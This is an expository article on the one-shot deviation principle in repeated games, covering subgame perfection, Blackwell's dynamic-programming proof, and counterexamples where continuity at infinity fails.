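# The one-shot deviation principle in repeated games: when checking single-period deviations is enough

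## Repeated games and what it means for a plan to be self-enforcing

A repeated game models a lasting relationship. The same players face the same decision period after period, and each can react to what the others did earlier. Economists use these games to study price-fixing among firms, trade agreements between countries, and farmers who share a pasture. In each case, the players would all gain by cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat, and often no court will make them keep their word.

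The one-shot deviation principle is used to check whether players would keep to a plan for a repeated game. A player can abandon a plan in infinitely many ways, such as by cheating once, in every third period, forever, or only after the other side has cheated. Under conditions that most models of repeated games meet, it is enough to check the deviations in which a player leaves the plan for a single period and then returns to it.

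### The game and its payoffs

The stage game is the game the players play once in each period. One example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from Ali's (2011) *Notes for Economics 200c*. Two players, Ann and Bob, simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
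| **Ann defects** | 4, −1 | 1, 1 |

Ann does better by defecting whatever Bob does. She gets 4 rather than 3 if he cooperates, and 1 rather than −1 if he defects. Bob is in the same position. If they meet only once, both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

Now suppose they play in periods 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, and each sees everything the other has done (perfect monitoring). A history is the record of all actions up to the current period. A strategy specifies what a player does after every history, including histories that the strategy itself would never produce. If Ann intends to cooperate in every period, her strategy must still specify what she would do today if she had defected yesterday. These cases matter because the consequences of leaving a plan are usually what keep people to it. A strategy profile is one strategy for each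 player.

Players care about the whole stream of payoffs, and they care less about later ones. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. A player who receives u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on gets the discounted average payoff

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …), or (1 − δ) Σ δᵗuₜ for short.

The factor 1 − δ turns the sum into a weighted average, so a payoff of 3 in every period gives an average of 3, and payoffs in the repeated game are on the same scale as those in the table. Ali points out that δ can stand for the probability that the relationship survives into the next period, rather than for impatience. If that probability is 0.9, the players expect to meet ten times.

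Suppose Ann and Bob both follow this plan: cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected, and defect for ever once somebody has. (Game theorists call it grim trigger.) If both keep to it, each gets 3. If Ann defects in period 0, she gets 4 at once and 1 in every period after that, which comes to

(1 − δ) × 4 + δ × 1 = 4 − 3δ.

With δ = 0.5 this is 2.5, so she loses by defecting. With δ = 0.2 it is 3.4, and she gains.

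The calculation separates today's payoff from all later payoffs, a split that is useful in general. A player's continuation payoff at a history is the discounted average of their payoffs from that history onward, counting the current period as period zero. It equals (1 − δ) times the current period's payoff plus δ times the continuation payoff from the next period. We can restart the count at any history because the players then face the same infinitely repeated stage game as at the start.

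### Plans without an enforcer

If a court would enforce a contract, Ann and Bob could sign one and collect 3 each. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) describes repetition as a substitute for the court because it can make cooperation worthwhile for people who pursue only their own interest. Thomas Schelling, who shared the prize, had observed informally in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy the chance of future agreements, which are worth more than the momentary gain from cheating. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences quotes the passage in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005).

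A plan with no outside enforcer has to deter deviations through what happens afterwards, so it must specify what each player does after a deviation. Suppose the plan is for both players to cooperate after every history. Ann can defect once and then return to the plan, for a payoff of 4(1 − δ) + 3δ = 4 − δ. For every δ below 1, this exceeds the 3 she gets by always cooperating. Greater patience would not deter her, because Bob will cooperate tomorrow whether or not she defects today.

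The standard test of whether a plan deters deviations is whether it is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile from which no player can gain by deviating, judged at the start of the game. This test is too lenient for repeated games, as Aumann shows with a different stage game. Rowena chooses between an even division, 10 for her and 10 for Colin, and a greedy one, 100 for her and 1 for him. Colin simultaneously chooses whether to acquiesce or punish, and if he punishes, both get nothing. If they play once, Rowena is greedy and Colin acquiesces. If they play forever, Colin can threaten to punish in every later period if Rowena is ever greedy, while Rowena plans to always divide evenly. Being greedy once would bring her 100 followed by zeros, a discounted average of 100(1 − δ), compared with 10 for dividing evenly. If δ is at least 0.9, she does not gain by being greedy, and Colin has no reason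 to punish her while she divides evenly, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

Colin has no reason to carry out his threat. If Rowena is greedy despite it, his plan gives him zero from then on, whereas acquiescing would give him at least 1 in every period, and 10 if Rowena goes back to dividing evenly as her own strategy requires. The strategies can still form a Nash equilibrium because, when both players follow them, the history in which Colin would have to punish never occurs. Such a history is called off path, and what Colin would do there has no effect on his payoff as judged at the start.

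Reinhard Selten's 1965 remedy was to require a strategy profile to be a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those that play never reaches. Such a profile is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium. According to Selten's later paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, the purpose was to exclude plans that prescribe disequilibrium behaviour in parts of the game that play does not reach. Colin's threat fails this test. Carrying out the punishment in grim trigger requires neither player to act against their own interest, because once Bob is going to defect for ever, defecting is also the best Ann can do, and the same holds for Bob. For the one-shot deviation principle, "self-enforcing" means subgame-perfect.

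### The least an equilibrium can pay

Some plans can be ruled out without detailed checking because they give a player less than that player could secure alone. This minimum is the player's minmax payoff, the lowest stage payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible to what they are doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann's best response is to defect whatever Bob does. She gets 4 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects, so the lowest payoff he can hold her to is 1. Randomising does not help him, since if he cooperates with probability p, she can defect and get an expected payoff of 1 + 3p, which is lowest when p is zero.

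In other games randomising does matter. One example is matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if two coins show the same face and loses 1 otherwise (Manea 2016, *Repeated Games*). An opponent who must commit to heads or tails cannot keep this player below 1, but one who tosses their coin can keep the player to 0.

No Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives any player less than their minmax payoff. Whatever strategy Bob uses, Ann can play the one-period best response to the action it prescribes after each history. By the definition of minmax, this gives her at least 1 in that period. If Bob retaliates later, she can best respond to that too, so she gets at least 1 in every period and therefore at least 1 on average. If a pair of strategies gave her less, she could profitably deviate in this way, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

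*Equilibria of Infinitely Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the same argument for players who care about long-run average payoffs instead of discounted payoffs. The argument requires that Ann can work out what she is responding to, and Manea notes that the bound can fail when the other players condition their actions on correlated private information.

A payoff at or above this floor is called individually rational, and this requirement can rule out plans that look reasonable. Suppose Ann and Bob agree to take turns exploiting each other, with Ann the victim in even periods and Bob in odd ones. Ann's payoffs are −1, 4, −1, 4 and so on, a simple average of 1.5. But the bad period comes first, so discounting lowers her average to (4δ − 1)/(1 + δ), which is 2/3 at δ = 0.5. No threat from Bob could make her accept this, because she can guarantee herself 1 by always defecting.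 A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium after every history, so the floor applies after every history too and limits how harsh a credible punishment can be.

### Checking a plan one departure at a time

A plan is self-enforcing only if every possible deviation is unprofitable, so passing the minmax test is not enough. The number of possible deviations is very large.

Each period of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, so there are 4ᵗ possible histories after t periods. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare chapter on repeated games, a strategy for two periods must specify five actions, one for the first period and one for each of the four histories that can follow it. A strategy for ten periods must specify 349,525. A deviation can change the action at any combination of these histories, so Ann has 2 to the power of 349,525 strategies for the first ten periods alone, a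 number with more than 105,000 digits.

Most of these differences do not affect Ann's payoff. If Bob's strategy is fixed and he does not randomise, her payoff depends only on the sequence of actions she takes, and over ten periods there are just 1,024 such sequences. But the game has infinitely many periods, and subgame perfection requires a new comparison after every history, for Bob as well as for Ann. As Ali says, checking the deviations directly is infeasible.

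The solution is to look at a much smaller class, one-shot deviations. A one-shot deviation departs from a player's strategy after a single history and follows it everywhere else. With two actions per player, Ann has exactly one of these at each history, which is to take the other action. A deviation, one-shot or not, is profitable if it strictly raises the deviator's continuation payoff at the history where it starts. If we measured payoffs from period 0 instead, a deviation at a history that never occurs would change nothing, and we would again miss Colin's empty threat.

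"Following the strategy everywhere else" means doing what the strategy prescribes given everything that has happened, including the deviation. When Ann defected against grim trigger in the calculation above, she also defected in every later period, yet this was a one-shot deviation. Her own strategy calls for defection once anybody has defected, herself included, so only her first defection departed from it. If she had cooperated after that, she would have deviated again each time she did so.

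Suppose that players observe all past actions and discount future payoffs, and that the stage game has finitely many actions. Then, by the one-shot deviation principle, a strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if no player has a profitable one-shot deviation after any history.

One direction of the principle follows from the definitions. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no deviation is profitable at any history, so no one-shot deviation is either. The converse is more surprising, and it is the part that saves work. If no one-shot deviation is profitable at any history, then no combination of deviations is, however long or complicated. The proof adapts an argument that David Blackwell developed for dynamic programming, the theory of how one person makes decisions in sequence.

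Suppose Rowena has just been greedy. If Colin acquiesces for one period and then resumes punishing, he gets 10 once and nothing afterwards, because Rowena's strategy is to divide evenly in that period. His continuation payoff is 10(1 − δ), compared with zero if he follows his own strategy. This one comparison shows that the profile is not subgame-perfect.

So far we have considered only deviations by one player at a time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan in which both defect after every history is self-enforcing for any δ, because a player who cooperates alone gets −1 instead of 1 and does not change later play. Yet both players would gain by switching to cooperation together, which would raise each one's payoff from 1 to 3. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, argue that when players can talk freely, the Nash property is necessary but not sufficient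 for an agreement to enforce itself, because a group may arrange a deviation that benefits all its members. In 1959, Aumann had proposed a stricter standard called strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can change its strategies together so that every member gains. Permanent defection fails that standard, but checking deviations by single players, one-shot or otherwise, would not reveal the failure.

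## Why single-period checks suffice: the argument from Blackwell

Because subgame perfection considers one deviator at a time, we can split a game between two players into two problems with one player each.

Once we fix Bob's strategy, Ann can work out today's payoff from each of her actions and the history it would lead to. She doesn't have to guess at his reasoning, because he is part of her environment. Ray (2006), in *An Infinite Extensive Form*, calls the result a "single player game" and treats it as an ordinary optimisation problem. If Bob randomises, Ann is unsure of today's payoff and the next history, so she uses expected payoffs.

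In Ray's terms, Ann's strategy is a perfect best response if no other strategy gives her a higher continuation payoff after any history. It is unimprovable if no one-shot deviation gives her a higher continuation payoff after any history. A strategy profile is subgame-perfect when each player's strategy is a perfect best response to the others', so the one-shot deviation principle holds if every unimprovable strategy is a perfect best response. We can prove this for one person in a fixed environment and then apply it to each player in turn.

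### Howard's method and Blackwell's theorem

Dynamic programming deals with this kind of problem. In *Some Finitely Additive Dynamic Programming*, Sudderth lists five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, a rule (possibly random) for which state comes next, and a discount factor. In Ann's problem, the states are histories and the rewards are her stage payoffs. Her action and Bob's strategy together determine the next state.

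In 1960 Ronald Howard published a method, now known as policy improvement, for problems with finitely many states. It starts with any policy, which assigns one action to each state, and calculates the policy's value from each state. It then checks whether taking a different action once, before returning to the policy, would do better in any state. The policy is changed to use the better action in those states, and the process repeats until no switch helps.

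Ann can use this method against Bob's grim trigger. Only two states matter to her, depending on whether anyone has defected yet. Suppose δ is 0.25 and she starts with the policy of always cooperating.

| Ann's policy | Value before any defection | Value after a defection | Single change that gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | −1 | After a defection, defect (0.5 instead of −1) |
| Cooperate until somebody defects, then defect | 3 | 1 | Before any defection, defect (3.25 instead of 3) |
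| Always defect | 3.25 | 1 | None |

Each round of switching raises the value of the policy in at least one state and lowers it in none. Ann has only four policies of this kind, so the method has to stop. With discounting, it does not stop too early, because any policy that a combination of changes would improve can also be improved by a single change. In a 1962 abstract reproduced by Celebratio Mathematica, an online archive of mathematicians' work, Blackwell credits Howard's book with solving the discounted problem for finitely many states and actions.

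Howard's finite case does not cover repeated games, because a repeated game has infinitely many histories and a strategy can treat each one differently. Blackwell allowed infinite sets of states and actions in "Discounted Dynamic Programming" (1965). In *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, Ray traces the principle's original formulation to that paper. In a discounted problem with bounded rewards, a plan is optimal if no change to a single choice, in any state, improves it.

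There is a short way to see why. Let V(h) be Ann's continuation payoff at history h when she follows her strategy. If she takes action a at h, let u(a) be her stage payoff against what Bob does there, and let V(h,a) be her continuation payoff at the history that results, again following her strategy. If the strategy is unimprovable, no action today does better than the one it prescribes, so at every history

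V(h) = the maximum over a of (1 − δ)u(a) + δV(h,a).

This is the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who founded dynamic programming. W(h), the highest payoff Ann could get from history h with any strategy, satisfies the same equation. Let D be the largest gap between V and W at any history. Today's payoffs are the same in both equations, and tomorrow's values, which differ by at most D, are multiplied by δ. So V and W differ today by at most δD. Since this holds at every history, D is at most δD, and because δ is below 1, D must be zero. The unimprovable strategy therefore gives Ann the highest payoff she could get with any strategy. Sudderth presents the uniqueness of the solution as an application of Stefan Banach's theorem about operations that shrink distances.

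Much of the difficulty in Blackwell's general setting is in whether good plans exist. Sudderth recounts an example from the 1965 paper in which neither the optimal value, as a function of the state, nor any good plan is regular enough for the standard (Borel) theory of probability. Later mathematicians needed a good deal of measure theory to fix this. A repeated game with finitely many actions avoids the problem because we can number its histories one by one.

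Existence can also fail in a simple game if the players have a continuum of actions. Ray gives an example due to Hellwig, Leininger, Reny and Robson. Player 1 picks a number x between −1 and 1. Player 2 sees it and picks a number y between −1 and 2. Player 1 gets x − y and player 2 gets xy. So player 2 picks −1 if x is negative and 2 if x is positive, and is indifferent if x is zero. Suppose player 2 would pick 2 in that case. Player 1 then wants x to be negative but as close to zero as possible, and for any negative number there is a better one closer to zero, so every strategy player 1 has is improvable. The one-shot deviation principle is still true here, but it only tests a given strategy and does not guarantee that any strategy will pass.

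In game theory, the principle suits a way of describing strategies that Abreu (1988) made systematic in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*. This approach represents a strategy profile as an initial path of play plus a punishment path for each deviation, including deviations from an earlier punishment. One can then check at each point on these paths whether a single deviation, followed by its punishment, would raise the deviating player's payoff.

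Fudenberg and Tirole's textbook *Game Theory* (1991) splits the principle into Theorem 4.1, for games with a last period, and Theorem 4.2, for infinite games whose payoffs are continuous at infinity, which roughly means that the distant future matters very little. Dall'Ara, in *Repeated Games with Observable Actions*, sketches proofs of both versions and notes that discounted payoffs are continuous at infinity whenever the stage payoffs are bounded. The stage game need not be the same in every period. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, proves the principle for any game that is played in stages with observed actions and is continuous at infinity, even if some stages offer infinitely many actions.

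### Undoing the last departure first

Game theorists usually prove the principle by comparing deviations directly. This proof is longer than the argument from the Bellman equation, but it shows how to find a profitable one-shot deviation when one exists. The first step deals with deviations that last finitely many periods.

Suppose Ann's strategy is unimprovable, so that for every history h and every action a

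(1 − δ)u(a) + δV(h,a) ≤ V(h).

Now let her deviate for n periods and then return to her strategy for good. She takes the actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, which lead her from the starting history h₀ through h₁, h₂ and so on to hₙ. Her payoff is

(1 − δ)[u(a₀) + δu(a₁) + … + δⁿ⁻¹u(aₙ₋₁)] + δⁿV(hₙ).

Take the last period of the deviation together with everything after it. This part of the payoff is

δⁿ⁻¹[(1 − δ)u(aₙ₋₁) + δV(hₙ)].

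The expression in square brackets is Ann's payoff from a one-shot deviation at hₙ₋₁, since she takes one action and then follows her strategy. By the inequality above, it is at most V(hₙ₋₁), her payoff there without deviating. So if she drops the last departure, her payoff stays the same or rises. She is left with a deviation of n − 1 periods, and the same argument applies to its last departure. After n rounds, no departures remain and her payoff is V(h₀). Her payoff never fell, so the original deviation gave her at most V(h₀).

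The order matters because the assumption covers only a single departure followed by a return to the strategy. In a chain of departures, only the last one has that form, since Ann deviates again after each earlier one.

LSE's *Summary of Lecture 2* presents the same reasoning as a search for a profitable one-shot deviation. If a player gains from a chain of deviations, we switch the last one back to the action her strategy prescribes. If the gain disappears, that deviation was responsible for it and is a profitable one-shot deviation at the point where it occurs. If some gain remains, the shorter chain is still profitable, and we repeat the step on it. The search must eventually find a profitable one-shot deviation.

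The first row of the table, where Ann always cooperates, Bob plays grim trigger and δ is 0.25, illustrates this argument. If Ann defects in periods 0 and 1 and then cooperates, she gets 4, then 1, then −1 for ever. Her discounted average is 3.125, which beats the 3 she gets by always cooperating. If we remove the second defection, she gets 4 followed by −1 for ever, which averages only 2.75. The second defection is therefore the profitable single-period deviation. Once Ann has defected, she gets −1 by following her strategy and 0.5 by defecting once more before returning to it. The first defection alone lowers her average payoff by 0.25, so anyone who checked only that deviation would wrongly conclude that she had no reason to deviate.

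The same procedure gives an exact account of what a deviation is worth. Write g₀ for the gain from the one-shot deviation at the first history, g₁ for the gain at the second, and so on, with losses counted as negative and zero where Ann does what her strategy prescribes. Undoing the departure in period t changes her payoff, as judged from the start, by δᵗgₜ. So the total gain is

g₀ + δg₁ + δ²g₂ + … + δⁿ⁻¹gₙ₋₁.

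In the example, g₀ = −0.25 and g₁ = 1.5, so the sum is −0.25 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.125. If no term is positive, the sum cannot be positive.

The argument barely changes when players randomise. If Bob randomises, Ann may be at any of several histories in the last period of her deviation. The inequality holds at each of them, and therefore on average, so she can undo all her departures in that period together without lowering her expected payoff. If Ann randomises among deviations, her expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from the separate deviations, so the mixture can be profitable only if at least one of them is.

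### Cutting off the distant future

A deviation can also go on forever. Ann might defect in every period, or in every prime-numbered period. Such a deviation has no last departure, so we can't undo it by starting from the last one and working backward.

The second step is to cut the deviation off, so that Ann follows it for n periods and then returns to her strategy. This doesn't change her payoffs in those n periods. All stage payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma lie between −1 and 4, so her average payoff from period n onward lies in that range whether she returns or not. The two averages differ by at most 5 and have weight δⁿ in her payoff for the whole game, so cutting the deviation off changes its value by at most 5δⁿ. In any other stage game, we replace 5 with the difference between the player's highest and lowest stage payoffs.

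Suppose δ is 0.9 and an endless deviation gains Ann 0.1. Play after the first 37 periods can contribute at most 5 × 0.9³⁷, or about 0.101, so it could account for the whole gain. After 38 periods, the limit falls to about 0.091. So if Ann returns to her strategy after 38 periods, she still gains at least 0.1 − 0.091, or roughly 0.009. This shortened deviation has a last departure, so by the backward step it can be profitable only if some one-shot deviation is profitable too. If her strategy is unimprovable, no such endless deviation can exist.

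The cut comes later when players are more patient. At δ = 0.99 it comes after 390 periods for the same gain of 0.1, and a smaller gain would take longer. Using the principle doesn't require calculating these numbers, because the backward step works for any finite number of periods. LSE's version leaves a larger margin by cutting at a date after which at most half the gain can be lost, which would be after 44 periods in the example with δ = 0.9.

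Together the two steps prove the principle for Ann. Bob's strategy was arbitrary, so the same proof works with the roles reversed and for any number of players.

### When single departures gain a little

Sometimes one-shot deviations from a plan gain a player a little, perhaps because the plan is only approximately right or because somebody checked it on a computer with rounded numbers. It would then be useful to know how much the player could gain by combining many of these deviations.

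The sum of one-shot gains answers this. It also holds for endless deviations, since whatever happens after period n has a weight that shrinks to zero as n grows. If no one-shot deviation gains more than ε at any history, then no deviation gains more than

ε + δε + δ²ε + … = ε/(1 − δ).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.1, ten times the largest one-shot gain. Part of the difference comes from the units. The current period makes up a tenth of the discounted average, so raising the average by 0.01 takes an extra 0.1 today. A player who gains an extra 0.1 in every period raises the average by 0.1.

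We cannot improve the bound without assuming more about the game. In the plan where both players cooperate after every history, a single defection always gains Ann 1 − δ. If she defects in every period, she gets 4 each time instead of 3, so she gains 1, which equals the bound (1 − δ)/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.99, each single defection gains her 0.01, but defecting in every period gains her 1, a third of her payoff from the plan. For very patient players, then, an "almost unimprovable" plan can be far from optimal unless its one-shot gains are small compared with 1 − δ.

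Sudderth uses the same sum to construct plans. To get a plan whose value is within ε of the best possible, it is enough to choose an action in each state that would fall short of the best by at most ε(1 − δ) if optimal play followed. The discounted shortfalls then add up to at most ε.

### What the proof used

Discounting is sufficient for the proof but not necessary. Ray's general theorem concerns a person moving through a decision tree, possibly an infinite one, where each path has a return. Instead of discounting, it assumes that returns satisfy continuity and consistency. Continuity means that for any path and any ε > 0, all paths that agree with it for long enough have returns within ε of its own. This assumption replaces discounting in the truncation step. Consistency means that if two paths run together and then part, and one is at least as good as the other judged from the start,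 it is also at least as good judged from the point where they part.

Taken literally, this form of consistency is slightly too weak when there are ties. Suppose Ann can stop now, or go on and later choose left or right. Today she values stopping at 0.5, going on and choosing left at 1, and going on and choosing right at 0. When the later choice comes, however, she will be indifferent between left and right. She plans to stop, and to choose right if she ever does go on. No single change helps her, since going on now would lead to right and a return of 0, and switching to left later gains nothing. But going on and then choosing left would give her 1 by today's valuation, so the plan is unimprovable but not optimal. Ray's condition still holds, since left is at least as good as right at both times. To rule this out, we also need the reverse condition, that a path at least as good from the point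 of parting is at least as good from the start. Discounted payoffs satisfy both conditions, so the principle still holds for repeated games.

We used this agreement over time in the proof for repeated games, when we applied an inequality that held at a later history to Ann's payoff from the start. Discounting a gain in period t back to period 0 multiplies it by δᵗ, which makes it smaller but cannot turn it into a loss. Ann therefore judges her later choices by the same preferences throughout, unlike a person who becomes more impatient as a temptation gets closer.

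The backward step also needed the inequality to hold at every history the deviation passed through. A deviation can take Ann to histories that her strategy would never produce, as in the example where the one profitable departure came after she had already defected. We cannot tell in advance which histories a profitable deviation would reach, so we must check them all. The truncation step needed payoffs in the distant future to have a negligible effect on the total. Bounded stage payoffs and a discount factor below 1 ensure this, though weaker conditions can be enough.

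The proof used V(h,a) both for the continuation payoff Ann expects today if she takes action a and for the payoff she will expect tomorrow after taking it. The two are automatically equal when she sees everything Bob has done and knows his strategy. If she sees only part of what he has done, she has to form beliefs about the rest, and what she expects today must then equal the average of what she might expect tomorrow, weighted by how likely she now thinks each case is.

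## How much the distant future may matter

The proof for repeated games cut off an endless deviation after finitely many periods, which works only if the periods after the cutoff have little effect on payoffs. In 1983 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine stated this requirement as a condition on games called continuity at infinity. A play is a complete sequence of actions from the first period onward. A game is continuous at infinity if for every ε > 0 there is a number K such that any two plays that agree in their first K periods give each player payoffs less than ε apart.

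A repeated game with a finite stage game and δ below 1 always meets this condition. By the calculation in the truncation step, a player's discounted averages from two plays that agree in the first K periods differ by at most δᴷM, where M is the difference between the player's highest and lowest stage payoffs. This bound shrinks to zero as K grows. In the prisoner's dilemma M is 5, so with δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, K = 6 is enough. A long-run average payoff fails the condition because the first K periods have no effect on it.

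He and Sun (2020) credit Fudenberg and Levine with using continuity at infinity to show that infinite games with finitely many actions have subgame-perfect equilibria. A slightly weaker condition is enough to test a given strategy profile. Continuity at infinity requires one K that works for all plays, but the truncation step considers only one deviation at a time. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically*, point out that K may therefore depend on the play. When players have finitely many actions at each point, the two conditions are equivalent in ordinary mathematics.

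### Gains that exist only in the limit

The simplest game in which the principle fails has one player. In Ray's example, a person chooses a or b in every period and gets a payoff of 1 if she chooses a infinitely many times and 0 otherwise.

Suppose her strategy is to choose b after every history, which gives her 0. If she deviates once, she chooses a one more time and still gets 0. The same is true if she deviates a thousand times. Her strategy therefore passes every single-period check, yet she could get 1 by always choosing a. The backward step of the proof still works here, since undoing the last of finitely many deviations doesn't lower her payoff. The truncation step fails because if she chooses a for only the first n periods and then returns to b, she gains nothing, however large n is.

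Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, give a two-player example, an "infinite centipede". Player 1 moves on odd turns and player 2 on even turns. Whoever moves can stop the game or continue. If the game stops at turn w, both players get −1/w when w is odd and 1/w when w is even. If nobody ever stops, both get 1.

Consider the profile in which player 1 always continues and player 2 always stops. The game ends at turn 2, and each player gets 1/2. To check for one-shot deviations, we have to look at every turn:

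- At an odd turn w, player 1 gets 1/(w + 1) by continuing, because player 2 stops at the next turn. Stopping gives −1/w.
- At an even turn w, player 2 gets 1/w by stopping. If she continues once and then returns to her strategy, she gets 1/(w + 2).

Every one-shot deviation makes the deviating player strictly worse off. But if player 2 never stops, the game continues forever and she gets 1 instead of 1/2, so the profile is not a Nash equilibrium and therefore not subgame perfect.

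| Turn at which player 2 first stops | 2 | 4 | 6 | 100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her payoff | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/100 | 1 |

Checking longer finite deviations would not have helped. The longer player 2 delays before stopping, the less she gets, so longer checks only make stopping at once look better. The failure occurs even though every payoff in this game lies between −1 and 1 and the players' interests are identical, so it requires neither unbounded payoffs nor a conflict of interest.

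### Only upward jumps do harm

We can see what goes wrong in the centipede game by varying c, the payoff from never stopping, which is 1 in the original game. The payoff from stopping at turn w approaches 0 as w grows.

If c is 0, payoffs are continuous at infinity. The profile is subgame-perfect because player 2 gets a positive amount by stopping now, less by stopping later and nothing by never stopping. If c is −1, payoffs are not continuous at infinity, because they jump down in the limit. The profile is still subgame-perfect, since never stopping is even worse for player 2 than when c is 0.

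If c is positive, however small, the profile is not subgame-perfect. With c = 0.01, it is still a Nash equilibrium, because player 2 has no reason to deviate at the start, where stopping gives her 0.5. But at turn 102 stopping gives her slightly less than 0.01, so she would do better never to stop. Single-period checks do not reveal this problem then or at any later turn.

Lower semicontinuity, which is half of continuity, is enough for the one-shot deviation principle. Payoffs are lower semicontinuous if, for every play and every number r below its payoff, all plays that agree with it for long enough also have payoffs above r. An endless play may then have a lower payoff than its finite approximations, but its payoff can't exceed all of theirs by some fixed amount.

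Lower semicontinuity is enough. Suppose a player has a profitable deviation that departs from the strategy infinitely often, and let r be the payoff from following the strategy. By lower semicontinuity, the player still gets more than r if they return to the strategy late enough. This shortened deviation has finitely many departures, so by the backward step some one-shot deviation is profitable. The proof doesn't use an upper bound on the shortened deviation's payoff.

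Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove this for games in which players move one at a time, see all earlier moves and face no chance events. The games may have infinitely many actions or players. Their theorem uses only each player's ranking of the plays, not numerical payoffs. It also allows other measures of how close two plays are, provided that under them the set of plays is compact and the plays passing through any given point in the game form a closed set. In the centipede with c = 1, no permitted measure makes the payoffs lower semicontinuous, because the theorem would then imply that the profile is subgame-perfect, which it is not.

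Downward jumps can cause a different difficulty. Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, gives an example from Ralph Strauch in which a person in state i can take a final reward of 1 − 1/i or move to state i + 1 and get nothing yet. Stopping later always gives a larger reward, but a person who never stops gets nothing. Every strategy can therefore be improved by changing the decision in a single state. No strategy is optimal and none passes the principle's test, so the principle still holds in this game.

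Researchers in dynamic programming had already worked out the one-player case. According to Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, Sobel assumed in 1975 what amounts to upper semicontinuity at infinity, the half of continuity that rules out downward jumps. Blair showed in 1984 that the other half, lower semicontinuity, is the one that matters. He gave an example of a plan that passes every single-period check but is not optimal, and proved that lower semicontinuity and a weak monotonicity assumption together exclude such cases. Streufert published another example in 1993.

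### Players who move only finitely often

The truncation step is unnecessary if every deviation already has a last departure. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger conclude that the principle holds without a continuity assumption when each player moves only finitely often along every play. This covers every game with a last period, including those with infinitely many actions, and some games that never end.

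Suppose, for example, that a different player moves at every turn of the centipede, and that they all have the same payoffs as before, including 1 if nobody ever stops. The profile in which players continue at odd turns and stop at even turns is now subgame-perfect. The player at an even turn w moves only once. If she continues, somebody else stops at turn w + 2, and she gets 1/(w + 2) instead of 1/w. A player who stops at an odd turn w gets −1/w instead of 1/(w + 1). All the players would be better off if everyone continued, but no player can make that happen alone.

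The condition concerns how many times a player moves in a single play of the game, and a player who moves only once may still have to plan for infinitely many situations. In Stackelberg's model of two competing firms, one firm chooses its output and the other responds. The second firm moves only once, but its strategy must specify a response to every output the first might choose. In a repeated game each player moves in every period, so the principle needs some assumption about the distant future.

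### When the stakes grow

Discounting ensures continuity at infinity in a repeated game because stage payoffs are bounded. In games where payoffs can grow without limit, discounting alone does not ensure it.

Suppose Ann owes 1. In each period in which she is still in debt, she can repay everything or roll the debt over, in which case it grows by the factor 1/δ. We can measure her costs in present value, leaving out the factor 1 − δ, which would scale all of them equally. If she repays in period t, the cost is

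δᵗ × (1/δ)ᵗ = 1.

The debtor's strategy is to repay immediately at any history at which she is still in debt. Waiting one period and then repaying costs her exactly as much as repaying at once, so no one-shot deviation is profitable, and neither is any longer finite delay. But rolling the debt over forever is profitable, because it reduces her cost to 0.

With δ = 0.9, the debt grows by about 11% per period and exceeds ten times its original size after 22 periods. A payment 22 periods away has a weight of about a tenth, so the growth of the debt cancels the discounting. Cutting off the endless deviation therefore brings back a cost of 1 in present value, no matter how late we cut it off.

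The outcome depends on how fast the debt grows. If it grows by a factor of g each period, waiting one period multiplies its present value by δg.

If δg < 1, waiting one period lowers the present value of the debt, so the single-period check shows that "repay now" is not optimal. This present value shrinks to zero as time passes, so payoffs are continuous at infinity. Payoffs are also continuous at infinity in other games with growing stakes, as long as the stage payoffs in period t are at most some constant times gᵗ and δg < 1.

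If δg is above 1, the single-period checks are more misleading than in the original example. With δ = 0.9 and g = 1.2, each period of waiting raises the present value of the debt by 8%. Every one-shot deviation from "repay now" is therefore strictly worse than repaying, yet never repaying still costs nothing.

A lender could restore the principle by refusing to roll over the debt beyond some limit. Ann would have to repay by a certain date, so she would have a last decision. In the original example, with g = 1/δ, repaying would cost her the same on any date she could choose, so repaying now would be optimal.

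Suppose instead that somebody owes Ann the money. Each period, she can collect the debt or let it grow by the factor 1/δ. Collecting it in any period is worth 1 in present value, and never collecting it is worth 0. "Collect now" passes every single-period check, as "repay now" did, but this time the strategy is optimal, because delaying forever lowers her payoff from 1 to 0.

### Rewards and costs without discounting

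The difference between collecting and repaying a debt is an example of a general difference between rewards and costs. In the 1960s, Blackwell studied problems in which a person maximises the undiscounted sum of nonnegative rewards, and Strauch studied those in which the person minimises the undiscounted sum of nonnegative costs. Ross gives short proofs of a main result from each, for problems with countably many states and finitely many actions.

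Blackwell's 1967 result is a one-shot deviation principle. A plan is optimal if and only if it is unimprovable, meaning its value satisfies the Bellman equation without the discount factor.

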